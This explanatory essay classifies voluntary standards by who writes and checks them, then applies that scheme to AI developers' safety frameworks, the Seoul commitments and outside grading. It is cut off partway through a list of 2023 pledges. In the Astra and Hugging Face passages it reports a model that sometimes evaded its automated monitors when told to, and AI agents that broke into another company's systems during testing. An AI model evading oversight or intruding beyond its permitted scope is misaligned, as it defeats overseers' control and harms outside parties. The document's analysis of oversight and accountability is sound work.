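# First-, second- and third-party voluntary standards and where AI safety frameworks fit

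## What do first-, second- and third-party mean?

A voluntary standard is a written set of requirements that a company commits to meet though no law requires it to. Such standards cover logging, chemical handling, working conditions in clothing factories and, in recent years, the testing of advanced AI models by the companies that train them. Researchers often classify them by who writes the rules or checks compliance. Under a first-party standard, a company writes its own rules and reports on itself. Under a second-party standard, an industry association writes rules for its members. Under a third-party standard, a body outside the industry checks the company and certifies the result. Some writers add a fourth party for governments.

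The distinction matters because buyers often cannot check a claim themselves. Someone who buys a plank can see whether it is straight and will find out within a year whether it warps, but cannot tell from the wood whether the loggers cut trees right up to the edge of a salmon stream. Matus (2010), in *Standardization, Certification, and Labeling*, uses the economists' term "credence good" for a product with a quality that the buyer cannot observe even after using it. A seller who protected the stream has no obvious way to prove it, and a rival who did not can print the same green leaf label on its timber at almost no cost. Buyers can therefore trust the label only as much as they trust whoever vouches for it.

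### Standard, audit, certification, accreditation

Suppose a timber company adopts a rule to leave every tree standing within 30 metres of the streams in its forest. The rule is a standard, which Matus defines broadly as specifications or criteria for a product, process or service. It sets a result that anyone can check with a tape measure. *Harnessing Consumer Power* (Parikh, 2004) calls standards that set a result performance-based. The company could instead have required itself to keep a written plan for protecting streams, train its crews in the plan and review it every year. Parikh calls this kind of standard systems-based. It prescribes management arrangements but no minimum result, so two companies could both meet it and leave strips of trees of very different widths.

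The common vocabulary for checking comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far specified requirements are met. Someone must set those requirements before the audit starts, so a visitor who walks through the forest and gives an opinion on whether the company treats nature well has not done an audit. An auditor would measure the strips along perhaps twenty of the two hundred streams, then compare them with the 30-metre rule and the felling records. She would have to infer the state of the other 180 streams from that sample, so it matters a good deal whether she or the company chose it.

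After an audit, someone has to decide whether the findings are good enough and issue a statement, a step that ISO calls attestation. The statement is a declaration if the timber company issues it and certification if an independent body does. A company that "certifies" its own timber is therefore only declaring something in ISO's terms, though everyday usage is looser. Parikh warns that a seal on a product is often a self-declared claim with no independent certifier, and that some seals appeared before any widely accepted standard existed. ISO also points out that even a genuine certificate is not a legal guarantee.

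A certificate may cover a forest or the planks cut from it. To cover the planks, a certifier has to follow the wood from the forest through the sawmill to the shop and make sure nobody mixes it with other wood on the way. Parikh calls this chain-of-custody certification, and not every scheme offers it. Without it, a buyer can't trace a plank to a particular forest.

Accreditation is the approval of a certifier or auditor by a body that checks its competence and independence. ISO uses the word only for those who do the assessing, not for the company being assessed. Parikh writes that accreditation serves to "certify the certifiers" and gives the example of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups and others founded in 1993. As she described it in 2004, the FSC accredited other organisations to certify forests and monitored their decisions, but certified none itself.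 An accreditation body does not have to be a public authority, because ISO allows its authority to come from contracts, market acceptance or the scheme's owner as well as from government.

### Two meanings of "second-party"

In 2001 Gary Gereffi, Ronie Garcia-Johnson and Erika Sasser sorted corporate codes and certification schemes into four groups in *The NGO-Industrial Complex*, published in *Foreign Policy*: a firm's own code, an industry association's code, certification by an outside group, and schemes run by governments or multilateral bodies. Mayer and Gereffi later gave examples of the first three in *Regulation and Economic Globalization*. Levi Strauss, the jeans maker, was among the first multinationals to advertise its own code, which it did in 1991, with provisions against forced and child labour. Nike, Reebok, The Gap and others followed. Mayer and Gereffi call these first-party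 codes and say that they had little outside credibility because each firm both announced the rules and monitored them. Their example of a second-party code is Responsible Care, which the chemical industry's trade associations apply to their members. In third-party certification, an external group that the firms do not control, often a non-governmental organisation (NGO), monitors them.

ISO starts from a different place. It does not ask who wrote the code, only how the assessor is related to the thing under assessment:

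- A first-party check is one by the organisation that provides the thing or is itself the thing under assessment. The owners of the thing and investors in it count as first parties too. So does an outside consultant who acts on the organisation's behalf and under its control.
- A second-party check is one by somebody with a user's interest in the thing, such as a purchaser.
- A third-party check is one by somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

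The timber company's own foresters are first-party in both vocabularies, but the two differ on almost everyone else. If a chain of builders' merchants sends an inspector to look at the streams before it signs a contract, ISO counts the visit as second-party, while the 2001 typology has no separate category for it. If the national timber association sends the inspector, the visit is second-party in the 2001 typology but has no fixed category in ISO's vocabulary. ISO mentions trade associations as possible owners of an assessment scheme, but whether an association's inspector is independent of a member company would depend on how much control the members have over her.

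The Levi Strauss code can count as first-party or second-party, depending on the definition. Mayer and Gereffi call it first-party because the brand wrote the rules and monitored them. But much of what such codes govern happens in suppliers' factories, and ISO treats an inspector whom a brand sends to a supplier's factory as second-party because the inspector acts for a purchaser. Classifications of regulators also differ. ISO lists regulators who apply consumer-protection law among its examples of second parties, alongside consumer advocacy groups, whereas the 2001 typology puts governments in the fourth group.

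Other glossaries define the terms differently. WhichFish, a seafood website, uses "second party" for an industry association or NGO that develops a standard, analyses performance against it and reports on compliance. It reserves "third party" for an accredited certifier that had no part in setting the standard. An environmental group that wrote a rule about streams and sent its own staff to check compliance would be a second party under WhichFish's definition and, on the most natural reading, a third party under Mayer and Gereffi's. Under ISO's, the answer would depend on whether the group represented users of the timber. An unexplained "second-party audit" in a company's brochure can therefore mean any of several things.

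From here on, "second-party standard" means rules that an industry association writes and polices for its members. Trade associations have run many of the best-known voluntary schemes, so they need their own category. Checks by a customer are called "customer checks" instead. A "first-party code" is a set of rules that a firm writes for itself, with the firm reporting on its own compliance. "Third-party certification" is a written statement, by a body independent of both the firm and its industry, that the firm meets a standard it did not write. That last condition is stricter than ISO's definition, which does not specify who writes the standard. "Fourth-party" covers rules that a government or an intergovernmental body sets or checks. ISO's test of control still applies, so a consultant who takes instructions from the timber company remains first-party.

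### Why one label is too coarse

Suppose the timber company shrinks its strip from 30 metres to 5 and hires an independent, accredited auditor. The auditor correctly reports that no strip is narrower than 5 metres, but the salmon are worse off than before. Calling the arrangement "third-party" would accurately describe the audit but wrongly suggest that an outsider also set the rule.

Something similar routinely happens with the ISO 14000 series, a family of environmental management standards. According to the National Research Council's *The Landscape of Certification Schemes* (2010), firms can choose their own performance baselines and then set up a management system to reduce their environmental footprint. An accredited outside body audits the system and issues a certificate, which does not cover products or production processes. The certificate is evidence that the company manages its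 environmental affairs in an orderly way, but not that it leaves wide strips along the streams.

A company can also adopt a demanding outside standard and then assess its own compliance. The National Research Council's *Certification's Place in the Toolbelt* (2010) lists self-certification to an industry or NGO standard, third-party certification and accredited third-party certification as separate tools. Ha's *Literature Review on Voluntary Social and Environmental Standards and Governance* (2012) describes a typology for fish products from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The typology classifies the method of certification (first, second or third party) separately from the developer of the standard, which might be a retailer, a group of producers or a non-profit. The same distinction is necessary for AI developers' safety frameworks, because an outside evaluator may be checking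 a company against a policy that the company wrote.

Two headings are better than one, but they still leave out money, publicity and consequences. Five questions cover the ground for most schemes:

1. Who writes the rule, and who can change it?
2. Who checks?
3. Who chooses and pays the checker?
4. What is published?
5. What follows a failure?

The table shows typical answers for the timber company under each kind of scheme. The company is invented, and real schemes vary.

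| | First-party code | Second-party standard | Third-party certification | Fourth-party rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writes and can change the rule** | The company | The timber association, by a vote of members | A standards body outside the industry's control | A ministry or an intergovernmental body |
| **Checks** | The company's own foresters | Association staff | An accredited certifier | A state inspector |
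| **Chooses and pays the checker** | The company | The association, from members' fees | The company, from a list of accredited certifiers | The state |
| **Published** | Whatever the company likes | Figures for the industry as a whole | The certificate and a summary of the audit | Whatever the law requires |
| **After a failure** | An internal correction | A warning, rarely expulsion | A deadline for repairs, then loss of the certificate | A fine or loss of the felling permit |

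As the row on payment shows, the timber company pays both its own foresters and the certifier. ISO distinguishes between independence and impartiality, which people often confuse here. It defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which it explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A certifier may take no orders from the timber company but still have a conflict of interest because it wants next year's contract. Matus observes that third-party certifiers can be self-interested, although she also reports that people are more sceptical of certification inside a firm or an industry association. Accreditation partly remedies this conflict of interest, since a certifier that passes everybody risks losing its approval, but it works only if the accreditation body examines the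 certifier's decisions.

Control over the rule varies just as much. The timber company can change its own code in an afternoon. Parikh describes Forest Stewardship Council working groups that draft national or regional standards in three chambers (environmental, social and economic), each with a third of the vote. A company that found the strips too expensive would have to persuade people who do not share its costs to change the standard.

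Outsiders can judge a scheme only by what they can see of it. The National Research Council's account of certification schemes notes that the effects of in-house programmes, such as General Electric's Ecomagination, are difficult to assess because the programmes lack transparency. Parikh points out that even when outsiders monitor a scheme, their reports may stay private. A logo also doesn't show what happens when an applicant falls short of the standard. Under the FSC rules that Parikh describes, major failings ruled out a certificate, but a forest with minor shortcomings could still receive one, with repairs to follow.

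The party numbers do not reliably show how strict a scheme is, although the checking of a single rule often does get stricter from left to right across the table. The 33/50 programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Matus describes, was fourth-party because the government ran it. It aimed to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent in its first two years and by 50 percent by 1995. Firms joined by choice from 1991, set their own targets and reported their own progress, and the agency did not penalise those that fell short. On most of the five questions, the programme looks like a first-party code. It nevertheless met its goals a year early, and participants cut their emissions by more than other companies did. Part of that gap may reflect which firms chose to join, but the programme is a reason not to assume that soft rules achieve nothing.

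### The governance triangle

An alternative classification sorts schemes by who governs them instead of by party number. In *The Governance Triangle*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) draw a triangle with states at one corner, firms at another and NGOs at the third, and place each scheme according to how large a share each kind of actor has in governing it. A scheme that firms run alone sits in the firms' corner, one that firms and NGOs run together lies along the side between them, and one in which all three take part sits in the middle.

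The triangle places the timber company's own code and the timber association's code in the same corner, because firms govern both. In the party typology, moving from the first to the second counts as an advance, even though it brings in no one from outside the industry.

Timber interests sit in the Forest Stewardship Council's economic chamber and vote on its rules, so the scheme lies between the firms' corner and the NGOs' corner. Its certificates are nonetheless a standard example of third-party certification under the party typology, a label that suggests a body wholly separate from the industry. Rasche, in *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, treats such schemes as a separate class from company codes and business-driven programmes, with members from both business and society who have roughly equal chances of input. Some of these schemes certify, but others, such as the UN Global Compact,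 promote broad principles without certification, so shared governance does not prove that anyone checks compliance.

States can be involved in a scheme even when the party labels don't show it. Ha recounts the sociologist Tim Bartley's research on how the FSC began. After Austria tried to restrict imports of unsustainable wood and was threatened with a challenge under world trade rules, its government gave the FSC the money it would have spent on making and enforcing its own regulations. The Dutch and Swiss governments later contributed too. A certification scheme that appears entirely private was in part a way for governments to pursue a policy they could not easily pursue by law. Whether this places the FSC closer to the states' corner depends on whether funding counts as a share in governing, since none of the FSC's three chambers was for governments.

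The triangle does not show who checks compliance. Two schemes can sit at the same point even if one sends inspectors into the forest every year and the other only collects signatures. Ha also summarises a proposal by Tracey Roberts, who thinks that sorting schemes by the type of organisation behind them makes it hard to compare how well they work. Roberts would sort them by regulatory task: setting the agenda, negotiating the standard, putting it into practice, monitoring and enforcement. In the timber company's case, an environmental group might have put the streams on the agenda, the association might have negotiated the 30 metres, an accredited certifier might measure the strips, and only the builders' merchant might be able to punish a breach, by no longer buying the planks.

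## Where does a company's own AI safety framework fit?

Many frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had proposed the idea. The developer writes the rules, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed, so a safety framework is basically a first-party code. Some developers now let outsiders check parts of the work, though how much they let them check varies a good deal.

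The people who devised these policies wanted them to put pressure on the companies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, describes the hope that frameworks would act as "forcing functions". If a company had publicly said that training a model above some level of ability was unsafe without certain protections, it would have a reason to build those protections quickly.

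### How a framework works

The wording varies, but most frameworks follow roughly this sequence:

1. The developer names the risks it will track. Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for capabilities that could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must also be able to test for the capability, and the harm must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021 and either immediate or impossible to remedy.
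2. It sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the risk became serious. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological threat.
3. It tests its models against the thresholds, usually during training and again before release. Testers have to work at drawing out everything a model can do, because a half-hearted test makes the model look safer than it is.
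4. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards attached to it. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves. Others limit what users can get the model to do.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer holds back the release. For the most dangerous capabilities, some frameworks also require it to stop development.
6. Senior people in the company decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead.

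Not every framework has all of these parts. In METR's comparison, all twelve frameworks included some safeguards on release, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Only nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to testing for a model's full capabilities. The parts that every company accepted are the easiest to promise. METR's count records only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence about oversight and a detailed procedure both count as accountability.

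Developers can set quite different thresholds for the same danger. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly caused by AI's own contribution to research. For example, if a developer's training compute and the efficiency of its methods each normally triple in a year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months. The baselines differ, but on pace alone Anthropic's threshold would probably be reached first. OpenAI's required response is stricter, because it would have to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic would have to carry out a list of security, monitoring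 and reporting plans.

### From test to release: GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026, an OpenAI model crossed the company's top cybersecurity threshold, called Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. For such a model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version of the framework did not specify them.

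On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place, and that it had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

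OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Since some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox when the browser opened a web page, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

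The safeguards had to cover both people misusing the model and the model acting without permission. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more, and it refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that used tricks to get harmful cyber help, up from 59 percent for Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use the advanced cybersecurity functions. Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and could stop a task. On 1 September OpenAI declared that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and two days later it released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

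It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its own rule. It delayed parts of Astra's development and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale training in the meantime. Whether the framework required a complete halt depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and OpenAI interprets that clause itself. OpenAI also decided what a Critical standard of protection meant when it already had a model that needed one, then judged that the model had met it. Such a standard would have been hard to write in 2025, before anyone had seen a model like this. The framework did impose a real delay on the company, but nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that 91.5 percent, together with the other layers, was enough.

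### The five questions

The table applies the five questions to the three frameworks.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writes and can change the rule** | Chief executive and a senior officer propose; the board approves | The company, with advice from an internal safety group | The company |
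| **Checks** | Its own experts; outsiders review some reports, and procedures about once a year | The internal safety group; leadership decides | An internal governance body |
| **Chooses and pays the checker** | Anthropic, with a trust's approval of those who review its risk reports | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| **Published** | The policy, goals and redacted risk reports | The framework and safety reports on models | The framework and summaries of model tests |
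| **After a failure** | Internal investigation and correction; the board hears of serious cases | Leadership decides, under a board committee's oversight | Internal decision |

Anthropic gives outsiders the largest formal role of the three. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, which must be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". The LTBT is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. The trust can't veto changes, but outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports need its approval, and it can request a review.

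The policy provides for two kinds of outside check. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a compliance review, which checks whether a developer did what its own framework says. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside reviewers of the risk reports comment on the reasoning, record disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Their work is closer to an adequacy review, an outside judgement of whether the measures are good enough to control the risk. Reviewers may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

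Anthropic must have a risk report fully reviewed only when the report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and when the public version omits important information. Anthropic went beyond this minimum by giving METR a private version of its August 2026 report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Under the terms, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

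Five days later, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether any existing model triggers compulsory outside review, and the policy lets Anthropic decide.

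OpenAI keeps more of the process inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group made up of its own leaders recommends safeguards and can recommend changes to the framework. "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Outsiders advise through OpenAI's risk assessment, which "where appropriate incorporates feedback from academic researchers, independent domain experts" and others. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company also began hosting embedded assessors, outside evaluators with staff-like access, in November 2026.

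Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most inward-looking of the three. An internal governance body must approve a written case for a model's safety before broad release, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. In *Frontier safety*, the company commits to "involve external parties to help inform and guide the approach" where "required or appropriate". The company decides what is appropriate, although new laws in California and the European Union now determine some of what is required. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest version overall but calls its new governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

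Companies often publish substantial documents about their safety work. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the discussion of misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) alone runs to more than 60 pages and includes a section on its own limitations. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished one, an automated method for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, nearly three months early. Readers can check the reasoning in such documents but mostly have to trust the company about the underlying facts.

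### What changed between versions

Because a developer can amend its own framework, the revisions matter as much as the text. The largest revision was to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2 (2025) summarised the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

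Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI concludes that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

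In the rewrite, Anthropic replaced the promise with risk reports, published goals and rules for outside review of the reports, and version 3.2 strengthened the trust's role. Anthropic also made promises that depend on rivals. The old promise would have applied whatever rivals did, which made it attractive but which Anthropic considered a flaw. Under the new promises, if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match them or wait until it can. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar dangers, both the board and the trust must approve.

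A company can also use its discretion to be more cautious than its framework requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and argues that a company that acts responsibly pulls its competitors along. Critics are unconvinced. Days before the announcement, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement on the risks the company was taking, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement.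 The pause is evidence that a first-party code does not stop a company from doing more than it promised, but outsiders could not require the pause and cannot prolong it.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributes this provision to growing competitive pressure. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements quietly, but the company would still judge for itself whether it had met them.

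The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts that society has to deal with part of the persuasion problem, but argues that OpenAI should keep watching for a model at the old Critical level because no society could cope with one. Google DeepMind moved the other way, and the September 2025 version of its framework covers harmful manipulation. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds OpenAI's second version better organised and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but says it still "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

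Smaller amendments can move a threshold or a deadline. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It disclosed the lapse, explained that the extra days had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. That may well have been sensible, since short deadlines had encouraged rushed work, but the timber company could change its own rule in the same way if it found a strip of trees too narrow. Under version 3.4, a doubling of research speed due to AI no longer counts toward the threshold if other factors slow progress by as much. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement but had found this hard to define. The new wording took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold.

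Some revisions are plainly stricter. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 raised the required security against misuse, adding protection from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. OpenAI has promised a broader framework after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all training and test runs in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the runs it monitors. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) treats the rewrite as a response to both that breach and Astra.

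### Grades from outside

Several groups have scored the frameworks without being asked to. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall came from practices that no company had adopted. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it was prepared to accept.

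The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a broader report card, the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts read public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, then gave letter grades in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Safety frameworks were only one of the six areas, so readers can learn little about them from the overall grade.

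Both exercises predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. The percentages also depend on how the graders chose and weighted their criteria. Someone who cares mostly about whether a company would really stop might rank the frameworks differently from someone who wants risk expressed in numbers. Graders who work from documents also see little of what happens inside a company, so a developer that ignores its own excellent framework could outscore one that follows a modest one.

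Such grades are independent, but they are not certification. No developer agreed to meet the 65 criteria, so a score of 35 percent doesn't mean that a developer broke a commitment, and it has no duty to improve. Developers also didn't open their records to the graders, as a timber company must when it applies for a forest certificate. The graders can't withhold a certificate, but they can embarrass a company or give it ideas, and a regulator or customer may use their criteria. Until a developer accepts a standard that somebody else wrote, an outsider can certify at most that the developer has followed its own standard.

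## Where do the Seoul commitments and the White House accord fit?

AI companies have also made joint safety promises to governments. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a shorter pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Although the companies in each pledge share a text, both pledges still resemble first-party codes, because each company writes the detailed rules for its own models and neither pledge sets a penalty for breaking it.

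### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu AI (China). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined the list in an update of 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

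AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, keeps the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments set out three outcomes in eight numbered paragraphs. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They assess a frontier model before releasing it. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They also describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

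The second outcome is accountability, meaning here that companies keep the promises they made under the first outcome and assign people and resources to them. The third is transparency. Companies publish how they are carrying out their promises, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial information too sensitive to justify publishing. They should still share the withheld details with their home governments or other trusted actors.

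Outsiders have only a small guaranteed role. Companies should consider the results of independent evaluations "as appropriate". They must also explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of models, whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. A company that involved none of them could meet this requirement by saying so.

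Before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, the companies had to publish safety frameworks showing how they had met the commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields, details of the thresholds were also due by then.

Because the science is developing, a further clause lets companies change their "approaches" to the three outcomes, as detailed in the eight paragraphs, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight versions of Anthropic's policy since the summit. The February 2026 version dropped the company's promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nobody has the authority to decide whether the clause allowed this. On a strict reading, Anthropic withdrew a promise that it had also made in Seoul, but on a lenient reading, the promise was one of the approaches that may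 change, and Anthropic did publish its reasons.

### Who has published a framework?

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, contained twelve in December 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six Seoul signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

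Ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, which was the easiest promise to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as failing to honour their commitment. Some of them may have published one since.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. But Anthropic's first policy predates the summit by eight months, and by 2025 companies could also see legal requirements coming in the European Union and California. No comparable group of developers stayed out of the Seoul process, so it is hard to say how many frameworks would have appeared anyway.

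The companies also promised more than to publish a document. METR's comparison showed that some of the twelve frameworks lack capability thresholds or conditions for halting development. A framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, which let companies define thresholds by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which they deploy a model. The lack of conditions for halting development is harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain.

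Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another version of the scoring study described earlier, put the median framework at 18 percent. Their criteria were not the Seoul promises, but some of their detailed findings do bear on the Seoul text:

- The text says, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often turned on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached.
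- The text requires public reasons for changes. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.
- The text requires explicit processes for a model that crosses a threshold. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, rated each signatory in a public tracker. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, its announcement in the Journal of Cyber Policy, credits many of the published policies with addressing serious dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models. The group's director called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and wanted the signatories to follow through.

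The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published new or updated frameworks that were more complete than earlier ones as American and European legal deadlines approached. It still described them as having "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who decides.

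### How companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House

An older pledge offers some evidence on conduct as well as on the wording of frameworks. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming);
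2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report what their models can and cannot do;
7. research risks to society;
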